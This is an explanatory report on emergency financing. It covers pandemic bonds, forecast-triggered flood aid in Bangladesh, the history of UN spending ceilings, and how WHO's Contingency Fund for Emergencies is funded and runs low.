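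In FA Magazine's *Investors Cash In On Ebola Bonds That Haven't Paid Out*, Mukesh Chawla, the Bank's senior adviser for pandemic financing, defended the bonds as a way to fill the gap between the start of an outbreak and the arrival of large-scale aid. They didn't fill that gap for COVID-19; the Bank had committed far more of its own money to poor countries before the bonds paid anything.

The financial defence is somewhat stronger. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums, and poor countries received almost twice as much. Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, noted that the payout exceeded all the public money put into the facility. But the Center for Global Development compared this reasoning to calling a lottery ticket a good investment because it won. One payout in three years is weak evidence of whether the price was fair.

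The Bank let the insurance lapse when the bonds and swaps matured on 15 July 2020. After months of criticism over the delay, a spokesperson said there were "no plans for a PEF 2.0", according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response* (2020). Daniel Clarke, a specialist in disaster finance, argued in Devex's *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* that the Bank should have improved the facility instead of dropping it. The facility closed on 30 April 2021.

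### A flood trigger in Bangladesh

Triggers had already worked well for other kinds of disaster. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, a Caribbean insurance scheme announced within hours that it would pay, because the payout depended mainly on the earthquake's magnitude. Floods on large rivers suit triggers even better in one respect, because forecasters can predict them.

In February 2020 the Emergency Relief Coordinator decided to spend up to $80 million from CERF on trials of this idea, covering droughts, cholera and floods. The plan for Bangladesh, *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), relied on forecasts for a single measuring station on the Jamuna River and had two stages:

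1. **Readiness.** A forecast ten days ahead gives a better than 50% chance that the flow will exceed 100,000 cubic metres per second, a level expected about once in five years. CERF releases the money, and agencies prepare.
2. **Activation.** A forecast five days ahead puts the water at least 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. Agencies distribute the aid.

The Coordinator approved the plan on 26 June. By then the agencies had written their projects and budgets, and CERF had set aside $5.34 million, about four fifths of it for the World Food Programme (WFP). Nobody could change the projects once the forecast arrived.

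The first forecast arrived on 4 July. Within four hours, the agencies had authority to spend, which CERF called its fastest allocation ever. WFP started phoning households to check their details. The second forecast followed on 11 July, and WFP sent more than half of the cash on 14 July, three days before the predicted peak. In 2019, CERF-funded cash had reached people about 100 days after a severe flood peaked.

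Most of this improvement came from writing the projects, choosing the areas and arranging the payments beforehand, and only a small part came from the four hours. The agencies had to advance their own money because a bank transfer from CERF could not reach their country offices in time. CERF later released $3.4 million for floods in Nepal within six minutes of a trigger, according to ReliefWeb, but cutting hours to minutes makes little difference if people receive the aid days later.

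The forecasts were also less dependable than their success in 2020 suggests. OCHA's Centre for Humanitarian Data tested them against records going back to 1987 and helped to adjust the thresholds. Even so, according to the plan, a readiness alert would have been followed by activation in only 40% of past cases. Another 30% would have had a readiness alert but no activation, and the rest an activation without an earlier alert. The planners limited the cost of false alarms by keeping spending before activation to a minimum and requiring agencies to return unspent money. They also guaranteed only one automatic payout in two years, so any further flood in that period would need a new decision.

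Acting quickly reduced the number of people WFP could help. It had planned to pay 55,500 households but sent cash to 23,434. WFP had time to contract only one mobile-money company, bKash, and could pay only people who had a working bKash account.

### What the early cash achieved

This restriction made it possible to study the effects. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment with 2,235 that were on the same lists but had no usable bKash account. Each payment was 4,500 taka, about $53, or roughly two weeks of a household's food spending. Interviewers telephoned both groups 10 to 12 weeks later.

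| Outcome | Without the payment | With the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Children ate at least three meals the previous day | 80% | 84% |
| Evacuated livestock before the flood | 17% | 21% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| An adult went a whole day without eating during the flood | 29% | 11% |

The last of these results is the most striking but also one of the less certain, because it comes from a smaller survey five months after the flood and depends on people's memories. By then the differences in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared, although adults in households that received cash were eating better. These households had also lost slightly less livestock and other property, but they did not borrow significantly less.

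The study was not a randomised experiment. Almost everyone surveyed had access to some kind of mobile wallet, so whether they had a working account with this particular company was partly luck. But people who keep an account active may be better organised in other ways, and the paid group had slightly more schooling. When Pople and colleagues looked only at people with no schooling, the gains in welfare were similar, but the effects on preparations and losses were no longer statistically significant.

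A larger limitation is that the comparison group received no cash, so the study could not compare a payment before the flood with the same payment afterwards. It does show that money helped, and the timing of the payments suggests that early money helped people prepare.

In *Fast Action for Floods*, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) compared early and late payments by randomly assigning 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive cash either within days of a flood's peak or at least a month later. Both groups received the same amount, $115 in Nepal and $41 in Bangladesh. Before the second group was paid, the first scored 2.4% higher on a measure of diet and reported less depression and greater satisfaction with life. The groups looked alike once both had received the money. Early payment therefore helped people for several weeks, with no apparent harm later, but did not leave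 them permanently better off.

Larger payments before worse disasters may do more. *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?* (Humphrey and Kurtz, 2026) reviewed the evidence for the aid organisation Mercy Corps. In north-eastern Nigeria, households that received $400 before severe floods ate no better than those paid afterwards, but they reinforced their homes and protected their belongings in time. In Mongolia, early cash helped poorer herders keep enough animals alive through an extreme winter. In Somalia, a single payment of $210 before a drought reduced livestock losses, while three payments of $70 did not. These comparisons suggest that a trigger should release enough money at once to pay for the protection people need. However, the countries differed in many other ways, and few of the studies followed households for long.

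This evidence supports paying early, but it supports triggers only indirectly, because an official with the same plan could have approved the same payments on the day of the forecast. Christian and colleagues also chose the recipients in both groups before the flood, so their trial does not measure how much money would go to the wrong places if the forecast were mistaken.

### When a trigger does better than an official

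The case for a preset trigger is strongest where officials have reasons to hesitate. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, WHO's leaders were reluctant to challenge governments and remembered the criticism of their H1N1 declaration. A threshold agreed in advance would have made it harder to delay the money or to favour a country with influential allies. A trigger also lets agencies plan around a known sum.

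A preset trigger still depends on someone supplying the numbers. Poor countries often lack the laboratories to confirm cases, so a trigger based on confirmed cases may work worst where people most need the money. Madhav and colleagues think the prospect of a payout might also lead a government to adopt half-hearted control measures, since money would be more likely to follow if they failed. A trigger that depends on WHO declaring an emergency still relies on a judgement, and WHO would gain from making the declaration if it receives some of the money.

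The decisive advantage of an official over a preset trigger is that an official can respond to events nobody described in advance. In May 2026, WHO released $50,000 on the day it heard of an unexplained illness on a cruise ship. A trigger could have done the same only if it included a condition for undiagnosed disease at sea, broad enough to cover this case while excluding ordinary outbreaks.

River floods avoid most of these problems. The Jamuna has decades of records, everyone can use the same reading from a measuring station, and forecasts arrive before the damage. A false alarm also wastes relatively little money, since the cash still goes to very poor families. Severe epidemics are rare, depend heavily on how people behave, and often begin with poor data. The two schemes' results in 2020 probably differed more because of the hazards they covered than because of how well each agency wrote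 its rules.

An official who can choose which events to fund can give in to pressure or spend the reserve on the wrong event, so this discretion needs a spending ceiling and checks afterwards. With a preset trigger, much of that scrutiny has to happen earlier, when the members agree on the threshold and the sum to be released.

### Combining the two

Most working arrangements leave some decisions to a rule and some to people. They differ mainly in what they leave to each.

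| Arrangement | What opens the money | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| PEF insurance | Measured conditions | How to divide the payout among countries |
| CERF plan for Bangladesh in 2020 | River forecasts | Whether to pay for any further flood |
| Gavi's First Response Fund | A WHO declaration or grade | Whether to spend, and on what |
| CFE, larger sums | WHO's grading of the event | The amount |

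Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, set up its $500 million fund in June 2024. A Gavi committee decides whether to release money after WHO declares an emergency or gives one a high grade. This allows the fund to cover diseases that were not listed in advance, but Madhav and colleagues warn that countries may not be able to predict which outbreaks will qualify, and may regard the choices as arbitrary. A trigger also saves little time if a committee or board must then meet to approve the money. The Pandemic Fund's emergency money for Ebola in 2026 also followed a WHO declaration, but the board's approval came up to 12 days later, according to the Pandemic Fund's *Statement from the Voting Members of the Governing Board* (2026).

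A fund can avoid that wait if the trigger automatically releases a fixed first payment and an official decides on anything beyond it. This suits dangers that instruments can detect early, such as floods. For a new disease, the reverse order may work better, with an official releasing a small sum while the evidence is thin and a trigger releasing much larger sums as reliable counts become available. Madhav and colleagues describe a similar sequence, in which a flexible fund pays first and insurance pays once an outbreak is severe.

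Existing mixed designs mostly protect against a trigger that fails to release money when it is needed. The PEF's cash window did this for Congo, and CERF can still make an ordinary grant if a flood doesn't reach the trigger threshold. Madhav and colleagues found no epidemic fund with an equivalent safeguard against paying for a false alarm. An official with the power to stop a payment could provide one, but agencies could then no longer count on the money when the threshold was met, and governments could again lobby over the decision.

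## How spending limits are set and what happens to them

A contingency fund can pay out only the cash it holds. The UN Secretary-General's authority for unforeseen and extraordinary expenses has no such limit, so member states need to set one in advance. Since 1946 they have raised the ceiling on what he can commit alone, but by much less than prices rose. The other main ceiling, above which the General Assembly itself must consider the matter, was $10 million in 1961 and had not changed by 2025.

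### Three levels of consent

Under the UN General Assembly's text for 2025, the consent the Secretary-General needs depends on the purpose and size of the expense.

| Expense | Whose consent he needs first |
|---|---|
| Up to $8 million in total during the year, if he certifies that it relates to peace and security | Nobody's |
| Most other unforeseen expenses, including any beyond the $8 million | ACABQ's |
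| More than $10 million arising from one Security Council decision | The General Assembly's |

If the Security Council asks for a panel of experts that will cost $1 million, the Secretary-General can certify the expense and start hiring, provided he has that much left under the $8 million limit. If he does not, he prepares a cost estimate and asks ACABQ to agree to the expense. If the panel would cost $12 million, he must take the matter to the Assembly, and call a session if it is not meeting. The text sets no maximum on what ACABQ can agree to when an expense does not come from a Council decision.

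Some small commitments also don't need ACABQ's consent. The Secretary-General can commit $500,000 a year for security measures. The President of the International Court of Justice can certify five kinds of court expense, such as pensions for retiring judges, up to a combined $362,500.

The Assembly adopted the 2025 text without a vote, according to the UN General Assembly's catalogue. It also adopted the successor for 2026, resolution 80/245, without a vote on 30 December 2025, according to the United Nations' *Resolutions & Decisions of the 80th session*. Eight million dollars would be only about 0.2% of the UN's regular budget for 2026, which was $3.45 billion according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves $3.45 Billion Proposed Budget for 2026*.

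### Ceilings per year, per event and per decision

A figure such as $10 million means little until members decide what to count against it.

With a yearly ceiling, members know the most they could owe, but less money may be left for a crisis in December than for one in January. In the United Nations' *Unforeseen and extraordinary expenses for the biennium 1994-1995* (1993), the Secretary-General reported on 17 December 1993 that he had committed $2,996,700 of the $3 million he was then allowed, leaving $3,300 for the last two weeks of the year.

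A ceiling per event, such as the CFE's $50,000 for an ungraded emergency, avoids this problem. But someone has to decide where one event ends and the next begins, which is hard when an epidemic crosses borders.

The $10 million ceiling now applies to each Security Council decision. Its older wording could also mean $10 million for all the decisions in a given period, and the UN read it that way in the 1980s. ACABQ described the consequence in the United Nations' *General Assembly resolution on unforeseen and extraordinary expenses* (1989). If the Secretary-General had already committed $9.8 million and the Council then made a decision costing $300,000, he would have to call a special session of the whole Assembly to discuss the $300,000. The committee called this "not a workable situation" and thought the UN had avoided it only through good luck and careful management.

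ACABQ proposed that the size of each operation should determine whether the Assembly had to meet. It kept the figure at $10 million but applied it to each decision separately, and later resolutions have used this wording. In practice this was a large increase, since five decisions of $9 million each would now total $45 million without going to the Assembly first. ACABQ recognized this and said it would consider adding a ceiling on the total, but the 2025 text has none.

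When a spending limit applies to each decision, people are usually tempted to split a large expense into several smaller ones. The Secretary-General cannot easily do this, because the Security Council makes the decisions and he only pays for them. An agency head who controlled both the decisions and the spending could easily get around such a limit.

### How inflation lowered the ceilings

The Assembly set the Secretary-General's own ceiling at $2 million in December 1946 and left it there for 43 years, according to the United Nations' *Unforseen and extraordinary expenses* (1999). The US consumer price index rose fifteenfold, from 21.5 in that month to an average of about 322 in 2025. The table applies this index to the original $2 million.

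| Date | Actual ceiling | $2 million of 1946, adjusted for inflation | Actual ceiling as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1946 | $2 million | $2 million | 100% |
| December 1989 | $3 million | $11.7 million | 26% |
| December 1993 | $5 million | $13.6 million | 37% |
| December 1999 | $8 million | $15.7 million | 51% |
| 2025 | $8 million | $30 million | 27% |

The three increases therefore recovered about half of the original value, and inflation has since taken back most of that gain.

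None of the increases was meant to restore the limit's 1946 value. In 1989 ACABQ said that the figure obviously needed updating, but it looked mainly at recent spending. The Secretary-General had committed $804,300 for four diplomatic initiatives in 1986, $1,664,000 for nine in 1988, and $1,835,800 for six in 1989 up to early December. Some of these last six, such as a $285,000 survey mission to Namibia, were preparations for much larger operations. ACABQ recommended $3 million, comfortably above that year's spending.

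The yearly limit of $3 million was sufficient for about four years. In 1992 the Secretary-General committed $1 million for a military liaison office in Yugoslavia and another $1 million for civilian observers in South Africa, which together used two thirds of the limit. He argued that an initial response used to mean a short visit by a few staff, but now sometimes meant sending a larger group for longer. He asked the Assembly to raise the limit to $6 million, and it approved $5 million.

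The $10 million ceiling has lost even more of its value. In 1999 the Secretary-General calculated that $10 million in 1961 was equivalent to $58 million at 1999 costs. The US index gives about $56 million for 1999 and about $108 million for 2025. In real terms, the cost above which a Security Council decision must go to the Assembly is now less than a tenth of what it was in 1961.

US prices are only a rough guide because the UN spends much of its money outside the United States. The comparison is also imperfect because the Secretary-General no longer needs to pay for all the same things as in 1946 or 1961. The most expensive of them, starting a peacekeeping mission, got its own funding arrangement in the 1990s.

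### A separate ceiling for peacekeeping

Until 1994 the UN Secretary-General had to start peacekeeping missions with the same spending authority he used for envoys and fact-finding visits. He could commit a limited amount on his own, or up to $10 million with the consent of the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ). On 23 December 1994 the General Assembly let him commit up to $50 million, again with ACABQ's consent, for each Security Council decision to start or expand a peacekeeping mission.

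Adjusted for US consumer prices, $10 million in 1961 was worth almost exactly $50 million in late 1994. The match may be a coincidence, but the Assembly had in effect restored the real value of the 1961 ceiling for peacekeeping and let inflation keep reducing it for everything else. By 1999 the Secretary-General no longer used his general authority for peacekeeping.

Even $50 million covers only the start of a large operation, and members keep control of the rest of the spending. In December 2025 the Assembly's budget committee approved commitments of up to $271.32 million for nine months of a new UN support office in Haiti, according to the United Nations. In 2014 the Assembly authorized commitments of $104.6 million for the UN's Ebola mission and the Secretary-General's special envoy on the disease, according to the United Nations yearbook.

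### Recurring missions paid for as emergencies

In early 1996 the Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, asked to raise his own limit from $5 million to $7 million a year. He also wanted a separate $3 million a year for starting peacekeeping missions without first asking ACABQ. He argued that the Security Council expected him to act on its decisions quickly.

ACABQ refused both requests in a March 1996 United Nations report. It said peacekeeping spending had probably peaked, at $3.2 billion in 1994, and was forecast to be only $1.5 billion in 1996. It also reminded the Assembly that the committee was in session for most of the year and available for the rest, so the Secretary-General could ask for its approval when needed.

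ACABQ's more serious objection was that the Secretary-General had used the authority for activities "that were not unforeseen" and that continued from year to year. The committee had already complained about special representatives and envoys. It thought that the Assembly had not meant the authority to be used to create continuing posts, and that better planning would leave more of the $5 million for expenses that were actually unforeseen.

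The argument about peacekeeping totals was weak, because a fall in overall spending is poor evidence of how often a new mission will need money at short notice. The complaint about recurring missions was strong, and the Secretary-General's office later conceded much of it. His staff reviewed the missions and found that the Security Council had extended several so regularly that they were no longer unforeseen.

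ACABQ's one concession was that any amount the Secretary-General spent under his own ceiling to start a peacekeeping mission should stop counting against it once the mission had a budget or the committee had authorised the spending. He could then have used the same allowance for another crisis later in the year. The Assembly took no action on the Secretary-General's report, and the ceiling stayed at $5 million.

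The remedy was to put the recurring missions in the regular budget. In December 1997 the Assembly approved an extra $10,241,100 for them, mostly for 1998. The Secretary-General later asked for another $5,326,300, and the UN separately set aside $1,543,600 for its office in Bougainville, an island in Papua New Guinea recovering from civil war. These sums total about $17 million, but his own ceiling for the same two years was $10 million. The missions would not all have fitted under that ceiling, so some had probably been running with ACABQ's consent.

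The next proposed budget, for 2000 and 2001, included $86.2 million for political missions that the UN expected the Security Council to extend or approve. ACABQ had agreed that the UN should budget for such missions before the Council formally renewed them. Members could then examine the cost in advance, but they were also setting aside money for some missions that did not yet exist.

### What the Secretary-General spent in 1998 and 1999

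In November 1999, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan listed all the money he had committed on his own authority over the previous two years. The figures for 1999 run to mid-October.

| Activity | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Representative for the Great Lakes region and special envoy in Africa | $1,560,800 | – |
| Special envoy's office in Sierra Leone | $920,000 | – |
| Office in Bougainville | $684,000 | – |
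| Representative for East Timor | $329,900 | $301,400 |
| Representative for the dispute between Guyana and Venezuela | $55,200 | – |
| Survey mission to Sierra Leone | $52,300 | – |
| Peace-building office in Guinea-Bissau | – | $2,147,200 |
| Security Council panels on Iraq | – | $331,100 |
| Office in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | – | $314,200 |
| Support for peace talks on Burundi | – | $262,000 |
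| Special envoy for the Congo peace process | – | $259,900 |
| Special envoy in Iraq | – | $209,800 |
| Studies of sanctions violations in Angola | – | $93,400 |
| Security Council mission to Indonesia | – | $75,000 |
| Information-gathering mission on Liberia | – | $43,900 |
| **Total** | **$3,602,200** | **$4,037,900** |

One office, in Guinea-Bissau, accounts for more than half of the 1999 total. A single field office can cost more than the ceiling allows, even when that ceiling would comfortably cover a dozen envoys.

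The Secretary-General also had less freedom than the phrase "his own authority" suggests, because he mostly decided how quickly to pay for something the Security Council already wanted, and much less often whether to do it. For about 86% of the money, the list gives a date on which the Council had acted on the matter. He started only a few activities, such as the representative for East Timor and the Liberia mission, without a Council action to cite.

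The list also shows that moving recurring missions into the budget had only partly worked. It includes the representative for East Timor in both years, although the cost must have been foreseeable by the second.

The totals are below $5 million only because Annan paid for other work from other sources. Governments gave $3,410,900 in voluntary contributions for similar activities in 1998, which brought the total cost to just over $7 million. Some missions drew on both sources. The Bougainville office, for example, received $353,900 from donors on top of the $684,000 in the table. Annan admitted that he had combined the two partly to avoid using up his ceiling.

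In 1999 he also needed about $1 million for expert panels on Angola and $1.4 million for a special envoy to the Balkans. Charging these to his own authority would have brought his total to roughly $6.4 million, well over the limit. He paid for them instead with what he called "fortuitous savings" on other political missions. Similar transfers within the budget had paid for most unforeseen expenses before 1968.

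The $5 million annual ceiling therefore limited only what he could charge to the membership as a whole without asking ACABQ. His activities cost more than that, and he went to individual donors for some of the rest. Annan objected to this on principle, arguing that peace and security are the collective responsibility of all members, so all should pay according to the fixed scale and gifts should only supplement those payments. A practical objection is that governments can influence which crises an agency head responds to if he depends on their gifts for urgent work. A low ceiling increases that dependence.

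### What the Assembly agreed to in 1999

After ACABQ said it was time to review the figures, prompting a request from Annan, he proposed raising his own ceiling from $5 million to $10 million and the other ceiling from $10 million to $25 million. On 23 December 1999 the Assembly raised his ceiling to $8 million and left the other at $10 million, according to the United Nations' *Unforeseen and extraordinary expenses for the biennium 2000-2001* (1999).

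The Assembly raised the amount he could commit on his own but refused to raise the amount he could commit with the consent of its own expert committee. Members apparently cared less about the small sums he could spend alone than about keeping large Security Council decisions in front of the Assembly, where every member has a vote, unlike in the 15-member Council. Governments outside the Council may have seen the $10 million ceiling as their protection against paying for decisions in which they had no part.

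The International Court of Justice used a quite different method, estimating its likely costs item by item, and got everything it asked for in the same resolution. It expected its president and one other judge to leave, estimated their pensions at $193,000 and $144,200, added travel and removal costs, and asked for $410,000 over two years instead of $180,000. It also offered to halve its $50,000 allowance for sessions away from The Hague, because it had not spent more than $5,100 on them since 1990.

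A spending limit based on a list of priced expenses is easier to defend than one based on a general need for flexibility. But the Court could write such a list because judges retire at roughly predictable times. Wars and epidemics are too unpredictable for this, and expenses that can be priced item by item arguably belong in the ordinary budget anyway.

Even these ceilings may have stopped following actual costs. Four of the Court's five allowances for 2025 are exactly half the two-year figures for 2000–2001, perhaps because officials simply halved the old figures when the UN moved to yearly budgets. The allowance for security measures was $500,000 for the two years 2000–2001 and $500,000 for 2025 alone, so the Secretary-General can spend twice as much per year.

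### The overspending of 2014

The Secretary-General's own ceiling was still $8 million in 2014, when he exceeded it by $905,000, or 11%. According to the United Nations yearbook, ACABQ noted this "with concern" and recommended that the Assembly ask him to observe the limits. ACABQ's report, *1st performance report on the programme budget for the biennium 2014-2015* (United Nations, 2014), has an annex on his commitments.

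In the same report, ACABQ recommended that the Assembly approve the revised budget estimates, subject to any adjustments that members' other decisions required. The Assembly adopted a revised budget on 29 December without a vote. Members had little choice by then, because the UN had already incurred the expenses and refusing to pay would have hurt its staff and suppliers more than the Secretary-General. If the only response to a breach is a request not to repeat it, a ceiling depends mostly on the good faith of the official bound by it.

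He could easily have avoided the breach by asking ACABQ to agree to the last $905,000, as the rules require. Poor monitoring is therefore a more likely explanation than an emergency too urgent to wait for the committee, though either is possible.

The overspending does not seem to have continued. A year later ACABQ reviewed another $16.6 million of unforeseen commitments in the United Nations' *Second performance report on the programme budget for the biennium 2014-2015* (2015). The Secretary-General had approved $3.3 million of this on his own authority, and ACABQ had agreed to the rest. The $3.3 million probably covers only 2015, because his commitments for 2014 alone came to about $8.9 million.

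| Period | Ceiling | Committed on the Secretary-General's own authority | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $2 million | $0.80 million | 40% |
| 1988 | $2 million | $1.66 million | 83% |
| 1989, to early December | $2 million | $1.84 million | 92% |
| 1993, to mid-December | $3 million | $3.00 million | 99.9% |
| 1998 | $5 million | $3.60 million | 72% |
| 1999, to mid-October | $5 million | $4.04 million | 81% |
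| 2014 | $8 million | $8.91 million | 111% |
| 2015 (probable) | $8 million | $3.3 million | 41% |

These are only eight years out of eighty, and mostly years when someone was arguing about the ceiling, so they probably make it look more restrictive than it usually was. How close spending came to the ceiling is also an unreliable sign of how much the Secretary-General needed. In 1998 he seems to have stayed well below it, but only because donors had paid for almost half of the work.

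Spending on unforeseen events varies widely from year to year, as it did between 2014 and 2015. A ceiling high enough for a bad year therefore looks generous in a quiet one, which gives members a reason to refuse an increase. This is less of a problem because ACABQ can consent to spending above the ceiling. In the 2015 review, its consent covered about four fifths of the money, so the $8 million limit mainly spared the committee from reviewing small sums.

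### Fixed, indexed, soft and absent ceilings

The Assembly renews the Secretary-General's authority with every budget, but it evidently does not review the ceiling each time and has mostly left it unchanged. The UN's net spending rose by 42% between the budgets of 2006–2007 and 2014–2015, from $3.7 billion to $5.2 billion, while his own ceiling stayed the same. Increases in the ceiling came when ACABQ or the Secretary-General raised the question and produced figures on recent use.

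One advantage of a fixed ceiling is that the official has to justify any increase. ACABQ used the 1996 request to question the recurring missions, and the UN moved many of them into the budget as a result. If the ceiling had risen automatically, the Secretary-General could have kept paying for them as emergencies for much longer.

None of the UN's ceilings is indexed, so the effects of indexing can only be calculated. If the Assembly had linked both ceilings to US prices from the start, they would have been about $16 million and $56 million in 1999. Annan had good reason to ask for more but requested only $10 million and $25 million. Full indexing would have given him more than he thought he needed, or at least more than he thought members would accept. Linking a ceiling to the size of the budget would lower it whenever the budget was cut. The cut of about 15% in the 2026 budget would have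 reduced an $8 million ceiling to $6.8 million, at a time when the UN had less spare money elsewhere to pay for a crisis.

Officials can exceed a soft ceiling for a good reason. One example is the $30 million that CERF's 2010 rules "normally" allowed for a single crisis. Soft ceilings work acceptably if someone has to explain each exception. The Secretary-General's ceiling is formally hard, but the members' response in 2014 made it rather soft in practice, and there is no rule about when he may exceed it.

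WHO can manage without a maximum for graded emergencies because donors have already paid in the CFE's money, so an official can at worst empty the account. Commitment authority is more dangerous because it creates debts that every member must help pay, including those that opposed the spending. Members can reasonably let an official spend a whole cash fund on one emergency, but an authority to create debts needs a written ceiling, even if they later forget to update it.

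## How the funds are refilled and why they run low

WHO can release up to the CFE's full balance for a graded emergency, but that balance was just $19.5 million at the start of 2026 (Cullinan, 2026, *Grim Warning of Dwindling Funds for Emergencies*). The target is $100 million. Without new money, the balance would have lasted about eight months at the 2025 rate of releases, or less than four weeks at the rate WHO spent at the start of the H1N1 pandemic. CERF is much larger but also far below its target.

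### Where new money comes from

Both funds depend mainly on voluntary gifts, which most governments decide on a year or so at a time.

The CFE also gets money back when donors pay for an emergency after WHO has started its response. Suppose WHO releases $2 million for a cholera outbreak and donors later give $5 million to the appeal. WHO can repay the fund from that money and use the $2 million again elsewhere. If donors give only $500,000, the response needs all of it and the fund has probably lost its $2 million. The 2015 proposal allowed for this by treating releases as loans that WHO could forgive at the end of each two-year budget if it had no other money to repay them.

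The third source is assessed contributions, which pay for the unforeseen expenses the UN Secretary-General has authority to incur. He doesn't have to ask for donations, but he does have to wait when members pay late.

A donor can also keep the money in its own accounts and promise to pay when the agency calls for it. WHO's 2015 proposal allowed such promises if WHO and the donor agreed beforehand on what would justify a call. This appeals to a finance ministry because the money does not sit idle in Geneva. But the agency then depends on how fast the donor can pay, and in 2014 donors' processing requirements held up the first Ebola money for weeks.

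### Why WHO's members chose voluntary money

According to the 2015 proposal, a good fund needs money that is free of donors' restrictions, arrives predictably and comes from many contributors. At the time, 20 donors provided more than 80% of WHO's funding, which the proposal described as a vulnerability. Assessed contributions meet these requirements, since every member owes them every year and none can earmark them. But members were unlikely to agree to a large increase.

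Filling the fund once would have cost members only about a fifth of one year's dues. These dues, called assessed contributions, made up 11% of WHO's $4.29 billion revenue in 2020, or roughly $470 million, according to WHO's *Report of the External Auditor* (2021). Members may have worried more about the precedent than the amount, because an increase in dues is hard to reverse and binds governments that never wanted the new activity. With a voluntary fund, each government could wait and see how WHO used the money.

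To make up for this, the Secretariat hoped to attract a broad range of donors, including companies in industries that an epidemic would hurt. It also suggested 10- to 20-year agreements, which would have guaranteed a minimum balance and given WHO a dependable income to borrow against in a catastrophe.

Only 28 of WHO's 194 members contributed to the CFE between 2015 and 2025, according to its list of contributors (WHO). Germany gave $138.2 million of the $353.0 million total, or 39%. The United States and Japan together gave another 23%, Japan in two large gifts and the United States in one.

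WHO members raised their assessed contributions in 2025, so the political obstacle was not permanent. But the money went to WHO's regular budget, which was in financial trouble. Swissinfo reported that WHO had cut its draft budget for 2026–2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion.

### The fund's account

The CFE's balance follows from simple arithmetic:

closing balance = opening balance + contributions + repayments and returns − releases

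"Returns" are unspent sums that go back to the fund from WHO offices, according to WHO's *Contributions*. The table compares gifts with releases in three recent years.

| Year | Contributions | Releases | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $80.0 million | about $88 million | about $8 million |
| 2024 | $22.0 million | $51.5 million | $29.5 million |
| 2025 | $10.6 million | $29.6 million | $19.0 million |

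In 2025, gifts covered only 36% of what WHO released from the fund, and the rest came from the opening balance and money returned during the year. Since the fund ended the year with $19.5 million, those two sources must have totaled about $38.5 million.

The balance was low because contributions fell even more than releases in 2025, and releases fell by more than 40%. WHO may well have released less because it had less money, though the number and type of emergencies also change from year to year. Cullinan instead attributes the low balance to demand for WHO's help, which was high that year, with 50 emergencies, 20 of them at the highest grade.

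Most of the fall in contributions came from two donors. The American gift of $50.0 million made up more than 60% of the total for 2022. Without it, that year's contributions would have been $30.0 million, less than the $34.5 million of 2023. Germany then reduced its gift from $23.3 million in 2023 to $10.6 million in 2024 and $110,081 in 2025. This cut equaled 97% of the decline in total contributions between 2023 and 2025. Norway became the largest donor by continuing to give about as much as it had in most recent years, between $4 million and $5 million.

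The $100 million target came partly from an estimate of what WHO would need to respond to as many as five serious emergencies at once, each for six months. That works out at about $20 million per emergency. At that rate, the fund had enough for one emergency at the start of 2026.

### How much comes back

WHO's External Auditor, at the time the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, published the fund's account for its first six years.

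| Year | Opening balance | Contributions | Net spending | Closing balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $0 | $14.3 million | under $0.1 million | $14.3 million |
| 2016 | $14.3 million | $18.1 million | $15.3 million | $17.1 million |
| 2017 | $17.1 million | $13.0 million | $11.8 million | $18.3 million |
| 2018 | $18.3 million | $40.0 million | $17.7 million | $40.5 million |
| 2019 | $40.5 million | $51.3 million | $59.5 million | $32.3 million |
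| 2020 | $32.3 million | $22.8 million | $24.2 million | $30.9 million |

The fund never reached even half of its target. (The auditor's text puts the money available in these years at $14–14.5 million, which cannot be right, since the table shows up to $40.5 million.)

WHO released more than $200 million over the six years, but net spending was $128.5 million. The contributions column contains only donors' gifts, so repayments must have been subtracted from the spending column. Roughly $70 million, or a little over a third of what WHO released, therefore seems to have come back, though a few million of this may be money that offices had received but not yet spent. The estimate fits the auditor's statement that annual reimbursements were between 30% and 50%.

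Because some of the money is repaid, each gift can fund more than its own value in emergency work. If 40% of every release eventually returns, a gift of $1 pays for $1 of work, then another 40 cents, then 16 cents, and so on, for a total of about $1.67. In general, a gift G supports releases of G/(1 − r), where r is the share that comes back. With the auditor's range for r, each dollar supports between $1.43 and $2.00 of releases. The actual figure for 2015–2020 was about $1.56.

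This is an advantage over a fund that only makes grants, but it cannot offset a collapse in donations. From 2021 through 2025 the CFE used up about $205 million after repayments, or $41 million a year. Donors would have to give about that much every year for WHO to keep releasing money at the same pace.

Some money was still coming into WHO's emergency fund in 2025. The balance was $22.9 million on 25 June, according to *紧急情况应急基金* (2025), an edition of WHO's mid-year update. WHO released nearly $11 million more by the end of the year, but the balance fell by only $3.4 million. Donors had announced almost all of that year's gifts by July, so the difference of about $7 million must have come from repayments, unspent money and gifts that they had promised but not yet paid, in unknown proportions.

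Repayment depends on the same governments as the gifts do, which is its weakness. When they cut aid, they give less to both the fund and the appeals from which WHO would repay it. WHO reduced its emergency appeal for 2026 by a third, to $1 billion, because donor funding was falling, according to Reuters' *WHO cuts appeal for health emergencies by a third to $1bln* (2026). In July it had less than half the money it needed for Ebola, according to CNA's *WHO says it has less than half funding needed to fight Ebola* (2026). Offices are unlikely to repay loans promptly when they cannot pay their own health workers.

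The funds also recover the least money from neglected crises, where an early release matters most. The largest case was the Ebola outbreak in North Kivu, in eastern Congo, for which WHO released $102 million between September 2018 and April 2020, about half of everything it had released from the CFE up to then. The CFE was meant to provide money until donations arrived, but WHO used it in place of donations. WHO admitted that this was outside the fund's original purpose and said donors had not given enough.

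The auditor objected to this use and took it as a sign of WHO's "inability to raise sustainable and reliable source of funding". It also criticised a release of $4 million in November 2020 to renew the contracts of staff working on COVID-19, which WHO described as a temporary loan. The criticism is fair under the rules, but without the money WHO may have had to scale back its response in North Kivu during a deadly epidemic.

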